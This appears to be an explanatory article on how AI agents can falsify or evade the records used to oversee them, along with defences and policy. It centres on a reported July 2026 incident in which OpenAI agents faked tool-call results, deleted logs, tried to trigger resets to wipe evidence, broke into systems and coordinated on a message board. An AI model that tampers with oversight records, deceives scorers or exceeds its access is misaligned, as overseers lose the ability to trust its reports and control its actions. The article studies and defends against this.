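Most ways to catch a misbehaving agent, including tool-call reviews and searches of its written reasoning, work only if the records match what happened. But an agent with shell access often works on the same machine that produces some of those records. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents used that access to falsify parts of their own transcripts.

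### Four places to interfere

Suppose an operator asks an agent to repair a program and judges the repair by how many of the program's tests pass. The result goes from the program to the software that runs the tests, then to a log, which a person or model reads. The agent can interfere at each point.

| What the agent acts on | Example | Is the log entry true? | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
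| The quantity measured | A program that gives right answers only for the tested inputs | Yes, the tests did pass | New tests |
| The sensor | Test software that reports a pass whatever happens | No, and it never was | Running the same tests on another machine |
| The stored record | "Failed" changed to "passed" in the log | Not since the edit | An earlier copy of the log |
| The reader | A misleading explanation that a grading model accepts | Yes, but the reader draws the wrong conclusion | A different reader |

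If a monitored system manipulates the quantity being measured, it is gaming the metric, the problem Goodhart's law describes. If it interferes with the sensor or alters the stored record, it falsifies the record. A log can also mislead its reader even when every entry is accurate.

Most defences cover only some of these points. If the operator keeps the log on a machine that the agent can't reach, the agent can't edit it, but the log can still contain false test results.

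### Measurement tampering as a research problem

Researchers studied this problem before there were well-documented cases. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. The usual remedy for one unreliable measurement is to add more, but this may not help if the system can manipulate those too.

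They built four collections of text examples to test whether a detector can tell real successes from fake ones. The simplest consists of short programs about a diamond in a vault. Three measurements indicate whether the diamond is still there: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether a printed description of the vault mentions a diamond. In one example the diamond is gone, but all three measurements still give the values expected of a diamond. Such fakes make up 10% of the harder training examples and real successes 40%, so when all three measurements look good, they are wrong one time in five. (The researchers chose these shares, so they aren't an estimate of how often real systems tamper.)

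The second collection has stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit, and the measurements are three checks by an auditor. The third is about edits to a text, and the fourth contains programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass if the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. This is closer to gaming, or to an ordinary bug, than to falsification, because nobody has tampered with the sensor.

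The detector learns from easy cases, where people can be sure that the measurements are right, and from hard cases, where it gets only the measurements and no labels showing which are fakes. One of the better methods learns from cases where the measurements disagree. If one measurement indicates that a diamond is present and the other two don't, something like a failed attempt at tampering has probably happened, and a detector that recognises failed attempts may also recognise successful ones.

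Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a detector trained on the true answers. On the stories, methods that examined the model's internal representations beat the baselines but were far from perfect, and some simple detectors tended to rank fake successes above real ones. On the faulty programs, the baselines beat the new methods. The researchers used small models and wrote the tampering into the examples by hand, so the benchmarks are weak evidence of how well detection would work on an agent that tampers on its own.

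Later work tried a more general approach, flagging any case where a model's internal activity looks unusual, without assuming what has gone wrong. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer normally when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained others. They measured detectors by AUROC, the chance of ranking an anomalous case above a normal one, on which random guessing scores 0.5. One detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked across all models and tasks.

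An earlier version of this test made detection look easier than it was. It used a single name for each kind of behaviour, so a detector could succeed by flagging an unfamiliar name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection improved on only one task and often became much worse. They conclude that the approach may be useful in low-stakes settings but needs considerable progress before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

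### What the July 2026 transcripts contained

Greenblatt and two others reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts for METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain clear evidence of falsified tool calls. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering.

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to submit a secret value that proves it broke into the target. The agents had found a shortcut to these values, and they were developing ways to falsify records because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any value obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an agent could have received full marks just by submitting the value.

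In the cases METR saw, whenever agents gave a reason for altering transcripts, it was to deceive this scorer, not people. They seldom wrote about hiding anything from people, and then only in vague terms. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, for instance by faking the results of health checks on OpenAI's infrastructure. Even if a false tool result is meant only to deceive the scorer, it misleads anyone who later relies on the transcript, including an investigator.

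The falsifications became more extensive within about two days. On July 9, agents added false text to the real result of a command, and by the end of that day at least 30 had done so. On July 11, false text replaced the real result entirely. Later that morning, an agent made its transcript show one command while a different one ran.

Some of the falsified results were easy to notice by comparing them with the commands. In one transcript, an agent runs a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST" and comes back without a pause. The agent's reasoning afterwards confirms that the test worked. All the successful falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests like this one. It found no transcript in which an agent had falsified many tool calls to achieve some further goal.

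Agents were less successful at altering what had already been recorded. Many had seen a secret value they weren't supposed to have and wanted to remove it from earlier parts of their transcripts, so they edited or deleted the log files they could reach. These changes had no effect on what METR read, because OpenAI had recorded the transcripts by a separate mechanism. The agents usually understood this. One reasoned that the scorer could probably still see the original, "but perhaps deletion helps".

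### What the investigators could not rule out

The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the language model that searched for cases missed several, including one by the agent that started the message board. METR therefore expects the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%.

More skilful falsification might also leave no evidence. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents achieved this, because it would then expect to see intermediate cases between the crude tests and perfect concealment, and it saw none. This argument is reasonable, especially as the agents freely shared their methods and celebrated each advance on the message board. But METR did not search the board thoroughly for announcements of greater success.

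The investigation also covered events only through July 13. According to OpenAI, agents broke into more of its systems after that date, and by July 19 they probably had enough access to edit or delete messages on the board. METR used a copy of the board that OpenAI made on July 20. METR considers it unlikely that anyone had altered the board in a way that matters, but can't rule it out.

Parts of the record were missing altogether. To estimate how much, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 of them. For six more it could identify the agent but not the action, and for one it found neither. METR concludes that it had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity, although with a sample of 100, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 86% to 97%.

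Some transcripts stopped too early, including one that ended three and a half hours before a message from its agent appeared. Others were missing a stretch because the agent's working environment had been reset. METR estimates that these resets removed 3–4% of the activity from the transcripts. The missing activity could include something important, because some agents hoped to trigger a reset to wipe the incriminating part of a transcript. METR is fairly confident that none had succeeded by July 13, since the agents had put a lot of effort into causing resets and repeatedly failed.

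The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. One apparent falsification seemed to have happened before the message board existed. METR thinks its date or the order of the transcript was wrong, or that it wasn't a falsification.

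The investigators could easily have missed the falsified tool calls. OpenAI had originally invited them for two days. On their first two visits they worked with up to about 285 transcripts, which contained only around 30% of the agents' activity in the attack, and their first search for deception found none of the falsified calls. They found them on the third visit, in mid-August, when OpenAI provided a much fuller set of transcripts. If they had written their report after the first visit, they would probably have said that agents tried to alter their records, but they would have had no evidence that any succeeded.

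### When a model reads the records

Many of the transcripts are millions of tokens long, so agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked as much of it as they could. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

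The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not notice any lies in the model's analysis, but isn't confident that it would have caught them. METR also worried that reading about agents that colluded could make the model more likely to collude with them, even if no one had planned that effect.

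This problem weakens some findings more than others. When the model flags a false result in a transcript, a person can check that transcript, so the 96 cases are fairly solid as a minimum. But when the model reports that no agent managed to change an earlier entry, or that hardly any tried to deceive people, a person would have to read everything to confirm it. The most reassuring findings therefore depend most on the model's competence and honesty.

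Outsiders can also plant misleading content in the telemetry that AI operations tools read. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) lists this threat as "compromised operational evidence". The harm depends on what the tool is allowed to do. A person can still question a wrong diagnosis, but a tool that changes network settings by itself may act on it within seconds. The survey finds fairly strong evidence for tools that only read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for tools that make changes.

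### Keeping records out of reach

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists telemetry tampering among the threats and recommends comprehensive audit logs that cover an application from the user's first prompt to the final answer. But logs are useful only if they stay accurate, and the most obvious way to protect them is to collect them where the monitored system can't reach them.

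In the July incident, every attempt METR saw to edit past entries failed because OpenAI kept a separate recording. But the results of tool calls came from the machines the agents were working on, and some agents had gained control of the component that reported those results. False results then went into the separate transcripts like any others.

An operator can add a sensor outside the agent's machine, such as network equipment that records every connection. Its readings don't depend on what the machine reports, but they contain less information. They can show that 2 gigabytes went to a certain address, but they don't show why the agent sent the data or, if the traffic was encrypted, what it contained.

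An agent can also gain access to systems that were initially out of its reach. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the package server more than once, and on July 19 they obtained credentials for a security tool's sensors. An operator therefore has to test what an agent can reach rather than rely on the list of permissions the agent was given.

Append-only storage allows new entries but prevents changes to old ones or their deletion, so an agent with ordinary permissions can't rewrite its history. Someone with administrator rights over the storage may still be able to turn off the restriction or delete the whole store. Append-only storage also doesn't check whether new entries are true.

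### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible, though it can't prevent them. Each entry has a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry affects all later hashes.

Suppose a log counts the files that an agent deletes each hour, and the true numbers are 12, 40 and 5. As a simple fingerprint, multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the new number, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from 1:

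- Entry 1: 31 × 1 + 12 = 43, which is less than 997, so the fingerprint is 43.
- Entry 2: 31 × 43 + 40 = 1,373, which leaves a remainder of 376.
- Entry 3: 31 × 376 + 5 = 11,661, which leaves a remainder of 694.

The operator keeps a copy of the last fingerprint, 694, somewhere else. The agent then changes the 40 to a 0. The entry no longer matches the second fingerprint, which should now be 336 instead of 376. If the agent also replaces the fingerprints, the chain is consistent again but ends in 451, which does not match the operator's copy.

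Now suppose instead that the sensor was already compromised in the first hour and reported 0 deleted files when the true number was 12.

| | True record | Entry 2 changed later | False first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1: files and fingerprint | 12, 43 | 12, 43 | 0, 31 |
| Entry 2: files and fingerprint | 40, 376 | 0, 336 | 40, 4 |
| Entry 3: files and fingerprint | 5, 694 | 5, 451 | 5, 129 |
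| Operator's copy of the last fingerprint | 694 | 694 | 129 |
| Result of the check | Match | Mismatch | Match |

If the first entry is false, every fingerprint is still correct and the last one still matches the operator's copy. The chain proves that nobody has changed the log since the operator made that copy, but not that the entries were true when written.

The fingerprint in this example is too simple for real use because other numbers that produce the same one are easy to find. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such matches. The saved copy of the last fingerprint also has to be recent. If the operator saves it once a day, an intruder can rewrite up to a day of entries and recalculate the chain without causing a mismatch.

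A hash chain would probably not have exposed any of the 96 falsified transcripts, because the results were already false when OpenAI recorded them. It would have exposed edits to earlier entries, which many agents wanted to make, but METR found no case where such an edit succeeded.

The agents had a similar problem on their message board, where anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on July 13, some began adding digital signatures to their messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and had sent a total of 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but not that the holder had a right to the name or that the message was true. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A hash chain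 likewise gives little protection to an operator who never verifies it.

### Comparing independent records

An operator needs another record of the same event to find an entry that was false from the start. The agents tested their own falsifications this way. One ran a command that should have created a file and printed some text. The transcript contained a printed result, but there was no new file. An operator with a separate list of the files on that machine could have noticed the mismatch. METR similarly compared messages with transcripts and found that some transcripts had ended too early.

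Comparing two records only helps if they don't fail together. Suppose an operator has two monitors that each miss 20% of faults. Out of 1,000 faults, the first monitor misses 200. If the monitors' misses are independent, the second misses 20% of those 200, so 40 faults (4%) escape both.

Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as a falsified transcript that both rely on. Both monitors miss those 100 faults, so the joint miss rate is at least 10%. Each monitor's other 100 misses can also overlap. If they are independent among the remaining 900 faults, both monitors miss about 11 more (900 × 1/9 × 1/9), for a total of about 111.

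Adding more monitors of the same kind hardly helps. Because of the shared cause, a third monitor reduces the number of missed faults only from 111 to 101, whereas it would reduce the number from 40 to 8 if the monitors' misses were independent. A third monitor that is no better than the others but uses a separate source, so that its misses are independent of theirs, would reduce the number from 111 to about 22.

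There is little evidence on how far monitors of AI systems are independent of one another. Johnston and colleagues found that tasks that were easy for one of their detectors were usually easy for the others. The scores of two detectors had a correlation of 0.97, which isn't surprising because both used the same internal activity of the model and differed only in how they calculated the score. The other detectors used different information, but their results were still fairly highly correlated. These were simple tasks on small models, and nobody knows whether monitors of real agents overlap as much.

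An operator can deliberately introduce faults and count how many two monitors both miss. If each monitor misses 40 out of 200 faults and their misses are independent, they should both miss about 8 of the same ones. If they both miss 22 of the same ones, they almost certainly share a weakness. The test covers only the kinds of fault the operator thought to introduce, so the monitors may share another weakness that it doesn't reveal.

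If a company has its latest model review that same model's transcripts, the reviewer will likely share some of the weaknesses it is checking for, even if the model never lies. A model from another developer is probably more independent. Human reviewers make different mistakes than models do, but they can read only a tiny fraction of the records.

### Treating gaps as alerts

An agent that can't write a false entry may still be able to stop a true one from being recorded, and the gap will go unnoticed if nobody expects an entry at that time. An operator can detect missing entries by numbering them, or by having each component send a short message (a heartbeat) at fixed intervals and raising an alert when one doesn't arrive. The OpenAI agents built a heartbeat system themselves to study the resets of their working environments. A program posted regular messages to the board, and the agents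 could tell that a reset had happened when the messages stopped.

Failed attempts at falsification can also cause gaps. Some agents seem to have crashed their own environments or lost the ability to run commands while experimenting. On the evening of July 9, another agent warned them to stop one such experiment after the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, and no more than four stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. This is consistent with the experiment having stopped them, but METR didn't have time to confirm it.

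Gaps are hard to use as a sign of falsification because they are common. Most of the transcripts that METR examined lacked some activity, often because of a reset. Suppose that all 96 falsified transcripts had a gap, and that 60% of the other 1,200 or so did too. If a monitor flagged every transcript with a gap, only about 12% of the flagged transcripts would be falsified.

An operator who keeps a separate record of resets can ignore gaps that match a recorded reset. If 95% of the harmless gaps and none of the suspicious ones matched, about 73% of the remaining alerts would be correct. The assumption that no suspicious gaps would match is the weaker one, because an agent that deliberately caused a reset would create a gap that did. Gap alerts also can't detect an agent that replaces a true entry with a false one, because that leaves no gap.

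## What is never recorded, or never seen by those who need it?

Operators discard most telemetry records to save money or protect their users, and what they keep is often split among companies that don't share it. A record that would make a fault obvious may therefore have been discarded, or only another company may hold it. Tampering accounts for few of the gaps in telemetry.

### Sampling and retention

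Suppose an operator keeps a random 1% of its traces, and a fault appears in five traces. The chance of keeping at least one of those five is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. The fault would have to appear in about 300 traces for the operator to have a 95% chance of keeping an example. Keeping 10% of traces raises the chance for five occurrences to 41%, but requires ten times the storage.

A 1% sample works well for common events. Out of a million requests it keeps 10,000, enough to estimate a 2% error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

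Some operators choose which traces to keep after each request has finished. They keep all the slow and failed ones and 1% of the rest. This works well for outages, but a silent failure finishes normally, so only 1% of its traces are kept. Random sampling is also unlikely to keep every trace of an event that involves several. If four agents each carry out one step of an attack, the chance that a 1% sample includes all four traces is 1 in 100 million.

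Records that survive sampling may still be deleted too early. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet during hacking evaluations. One case dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. If the company had deleted transcripts after 90 days, the record of that case would have been gone by then.

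Keeping everything creates a search problem instead. If an automated search wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless transcripts, people would have to read about 4,800 false alarms to find the four cases.

### Redaction

Operators often remove personal details before they store a conversation, which can hide faults. For example, if a chatbot starts giving customers an outdated phone number and the software replaces every stored phone number with the word "PHONE", the right and wrong numbers look identical in the log.

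A better method replaces each number with a code, so that the same number always gets the same code. The operator can then check whether the chatbot's answers contain the code for the right number. The calculation that produces the code has to include a secret key, because a computer could otherwise try all ten billion ten-digit numbers.

Redaction can also remove too little. Rao and colleagues cite an analysis of chatbot conversations that included sexually explicit stories, in which software that looks for personal details missed most of the sensitive material. Such software can miss a very private story if it contains no name or address.

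### Logs split among several companies

An insurer that offers its customers a chatbot usually rents the model from one company and may rent servers from another. The insurer, its suppliers and the customer each have a different part of the evidence.

| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The prompt, the answer, and the server that produced it | Whether the documents in the prompt were current, and what happened after the answer |
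| Cloud company | Load, hardware faults and network traffic | Whether an answer was right |
| Deployer (the insurer) | The customer's question, the documents retrieved and the tool results | Which of the provider's servers answered, and what had changed on it |
| Customer | Whether the claim was paid | Almost everything else |

If the chatbot quotes last year's terms because the insurer's search tool found an old document, the provider sees an answer that matches the document. If the provider sends the request to a faulty server, the insurer sees only a bad answer. To find out which happened, someone has to match the two companies' records, so both must have kept the request and stored the same identifier for it. If each keeps its own random 1% of requests, only 1 request in 10,000 is in both samples.

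Models that run on a user's own machine may send no telemetry to anyone. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer publishes the parameters, and one participant in a NIST workshop called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Users can keep complete records of their own use, and no provider can replace the model without their knowledge. But a fault that affects 1 answer in 10,000 looks like bad luck to each user, and nobody combines their observations. Employers similarly lack telemetry when staff use personal AI accounts for work.

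### What the NIST workshops found

The widest survey of these problems is NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, which NIST announced on March 9, 2026 (*New Report*). Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted participants' comments into themes, and excerpts from the papers went into the same scheme, which has six categories of monitoring.

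| Category | What it asks | One obstacle in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Drift is hard to detect because correct answers come late or never |
| Operational | Does the infrastructure provide a steady service? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How do people and the system interact? | Few people study what telemetry shows about usage |
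| Security | Is the system open to attack or misuse? | A system may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Many organisations don't track violations of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | What are the wider effects on people? | Nobody can easily follow an open-weight model after its release |

In every category, developers, hosts and deployers each have only partial information, and privacy law or promises to business customers may prevent them from sharing it. They also have weak incentives to look. Participants noted that companies gain little by reporting incidents, and that no one builds monitoring until customers want it.

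Comments from workshops are good evidence that an obstacle exists, since someone who works in the field has run into it or worries about it. They are poor evidence of how common or costly it is. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and are only "near-verbatim". The two smaller workshops were by invitation. At the largest, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors. (Rao and colleagues give a total of more than 250 participants, but the figures for the three workshops add up to 216.)

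The number of comments in a category is even harder to interpret. Operational monitoring received relatively few comments, which could mean that it works well or that few infrastructure engineers took part. The finding on deceptive behaviour rests mainly on participants' questions and on papers that describe what a system could do. The literature review stopped in June 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts, so the concern about deceptive behaviour has much better support now than in the report.

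### Privacy against diagnosis

Engineers have a strong reason to want access to conversations, because many silent failures are visible only there. For example, Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its search for the cause of its 2025 faults. Access also helps other users when an engineer reads one bad answer and fixes the cause.

One argument for privacy is that some people use chatbots for therapy, and few would say the same things with an engineer in the room. A thief, a court or a curious employee can get hold of a stored conversation. Removing names isn't always enough, because the time and details of an incident may reveal who the user was. Monitoring could also make a chatbot's answers worse if users who expect someone to read their messages leave out an embarrassing symptom.

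The severity of the conflict depends on whose data the records contain. It is weakest for agents in a company's own tests, where no customer is involved, so privacy is a poor reason for deleting those transcripts early. It is severe in consumer chat. A common compromise is to let engineers read a conversation only after the user has reported it, but this works only for faults that users notice, and someone who believes a false medical claim has no reason to report it.

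Another approach is to let software read the conversations and show people only aggregate results. In Anthropic's Clio, the best-known example, a language model summarises each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Clio leaves out groups that are too small, since a description of three people's conversations could identify them.

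This is useful for finding out what people use a chatbot for, but it can miss faults that are rare or spread across many topics. Suppose a tool sorts a million conversations into 2,000 groups by topic and hides any group with fewer than 100. If the chatbot gives a wrong dose for one uncommon drug in 40 conversations, they will be either hidden or absorbed into a larger group about medicines. If a stray foreign word appears in 1,000 conversations on all sorts of topics, that averages one case for every two groups. The word probably won't appear in the summaries, because it has nothing to do with the topic.

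The operator can do much better by asking a specific question about each conversation, such as whether the answer contains characters from a script the user didn't use, and counting the results by server. Nobody has to read a conversation to compare the counts, but someone has to think of the question first. More detail means less privacy, which Clio's developers call a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". They also acknowledge that Clio can't establish what a user intended.

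### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires some record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit.

- The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer.
- Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless another law, especially on data protection, requires something else.
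- Providers must run a post-market monitoring system, which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after its release. The data can come from deployers or other sources.

The logging duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the listed uses, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products.

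How much the required logs reveal will depend on which events companies choose to record. The Act gives a detailed list only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the wording is broad enough that a log of times, versions and errors might satisfy it, even though such a log would miss most silent failures. Technical standards may require companies to record more.

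Post-market monitoring is more promising because it concerns performance rather than events. But a lender that deletes the model's original inputs after six months can't compare them with later defaults. The requirement that the retention period suit the system's purpose should prevent this, but the six-month figure is much easier to enforce. Six months would also have been too short for Anthropic's January case, since every January transcript would have been gone by August.

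That case and the attack on Hugging Face also fall outside these duties, because the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. Most chatbots and coding agents fall outside them too, because they aren't high-risk systems. The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, including a duty to report serious incidents, but a company can report only the incidents it knows about.

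### What outside evaluators may see

The Act lets authorities request the logs of high-risk systems. Other outsiders see only what companies agree to show them, which until recently was often just a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a model at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development.

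In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes their access as "comparable to an employee's", but says there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see.

Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. On October 15, 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive this access. Six METR employees have company hardware and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the withheld information.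 Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

News reports disagree about whether METR can see Anthropic's customer data. NDTV lists it as off limits, along with legally privileged information and model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic may redact it from what METR publishes. If NDTV is right, METR can examine Anthropic's internal agents but can't check whether customers are getting worse answers.

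OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table summarises their access, based on their own announcements and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it may examine | Main limits |
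|---|---|---|
| METR | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records | One large training run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research | Selected models, relevant training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests of alignment (whether models behave as intended) | Six weeks; only approved models, documents and researchers |
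| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

This is still much more than outsiders usually get. Monitoring records let METR look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed, which a test of the finished model can't do. Access to training data matters too. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective, and the one team without that access failed.

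But a review of one training run may miss behaviour that spreads between runs, as the agents' use of a shared message board did. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the assessors credible, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This is a serious omission because assessors who see only the models' records could miss a failure like the one before the July attack, when staff noticed the first warning sign but their observation never reached the leaders responsible for incidents. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

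Assessors also face limits on what they can publish and when. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is reasonable for an exploitable security flaw, but it also delays bad news. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its own work an essential part of the agreement. Without it, readers could assume that Apollo had looked for a problem and found none, when it had found one but wasn't allowed to publish it.
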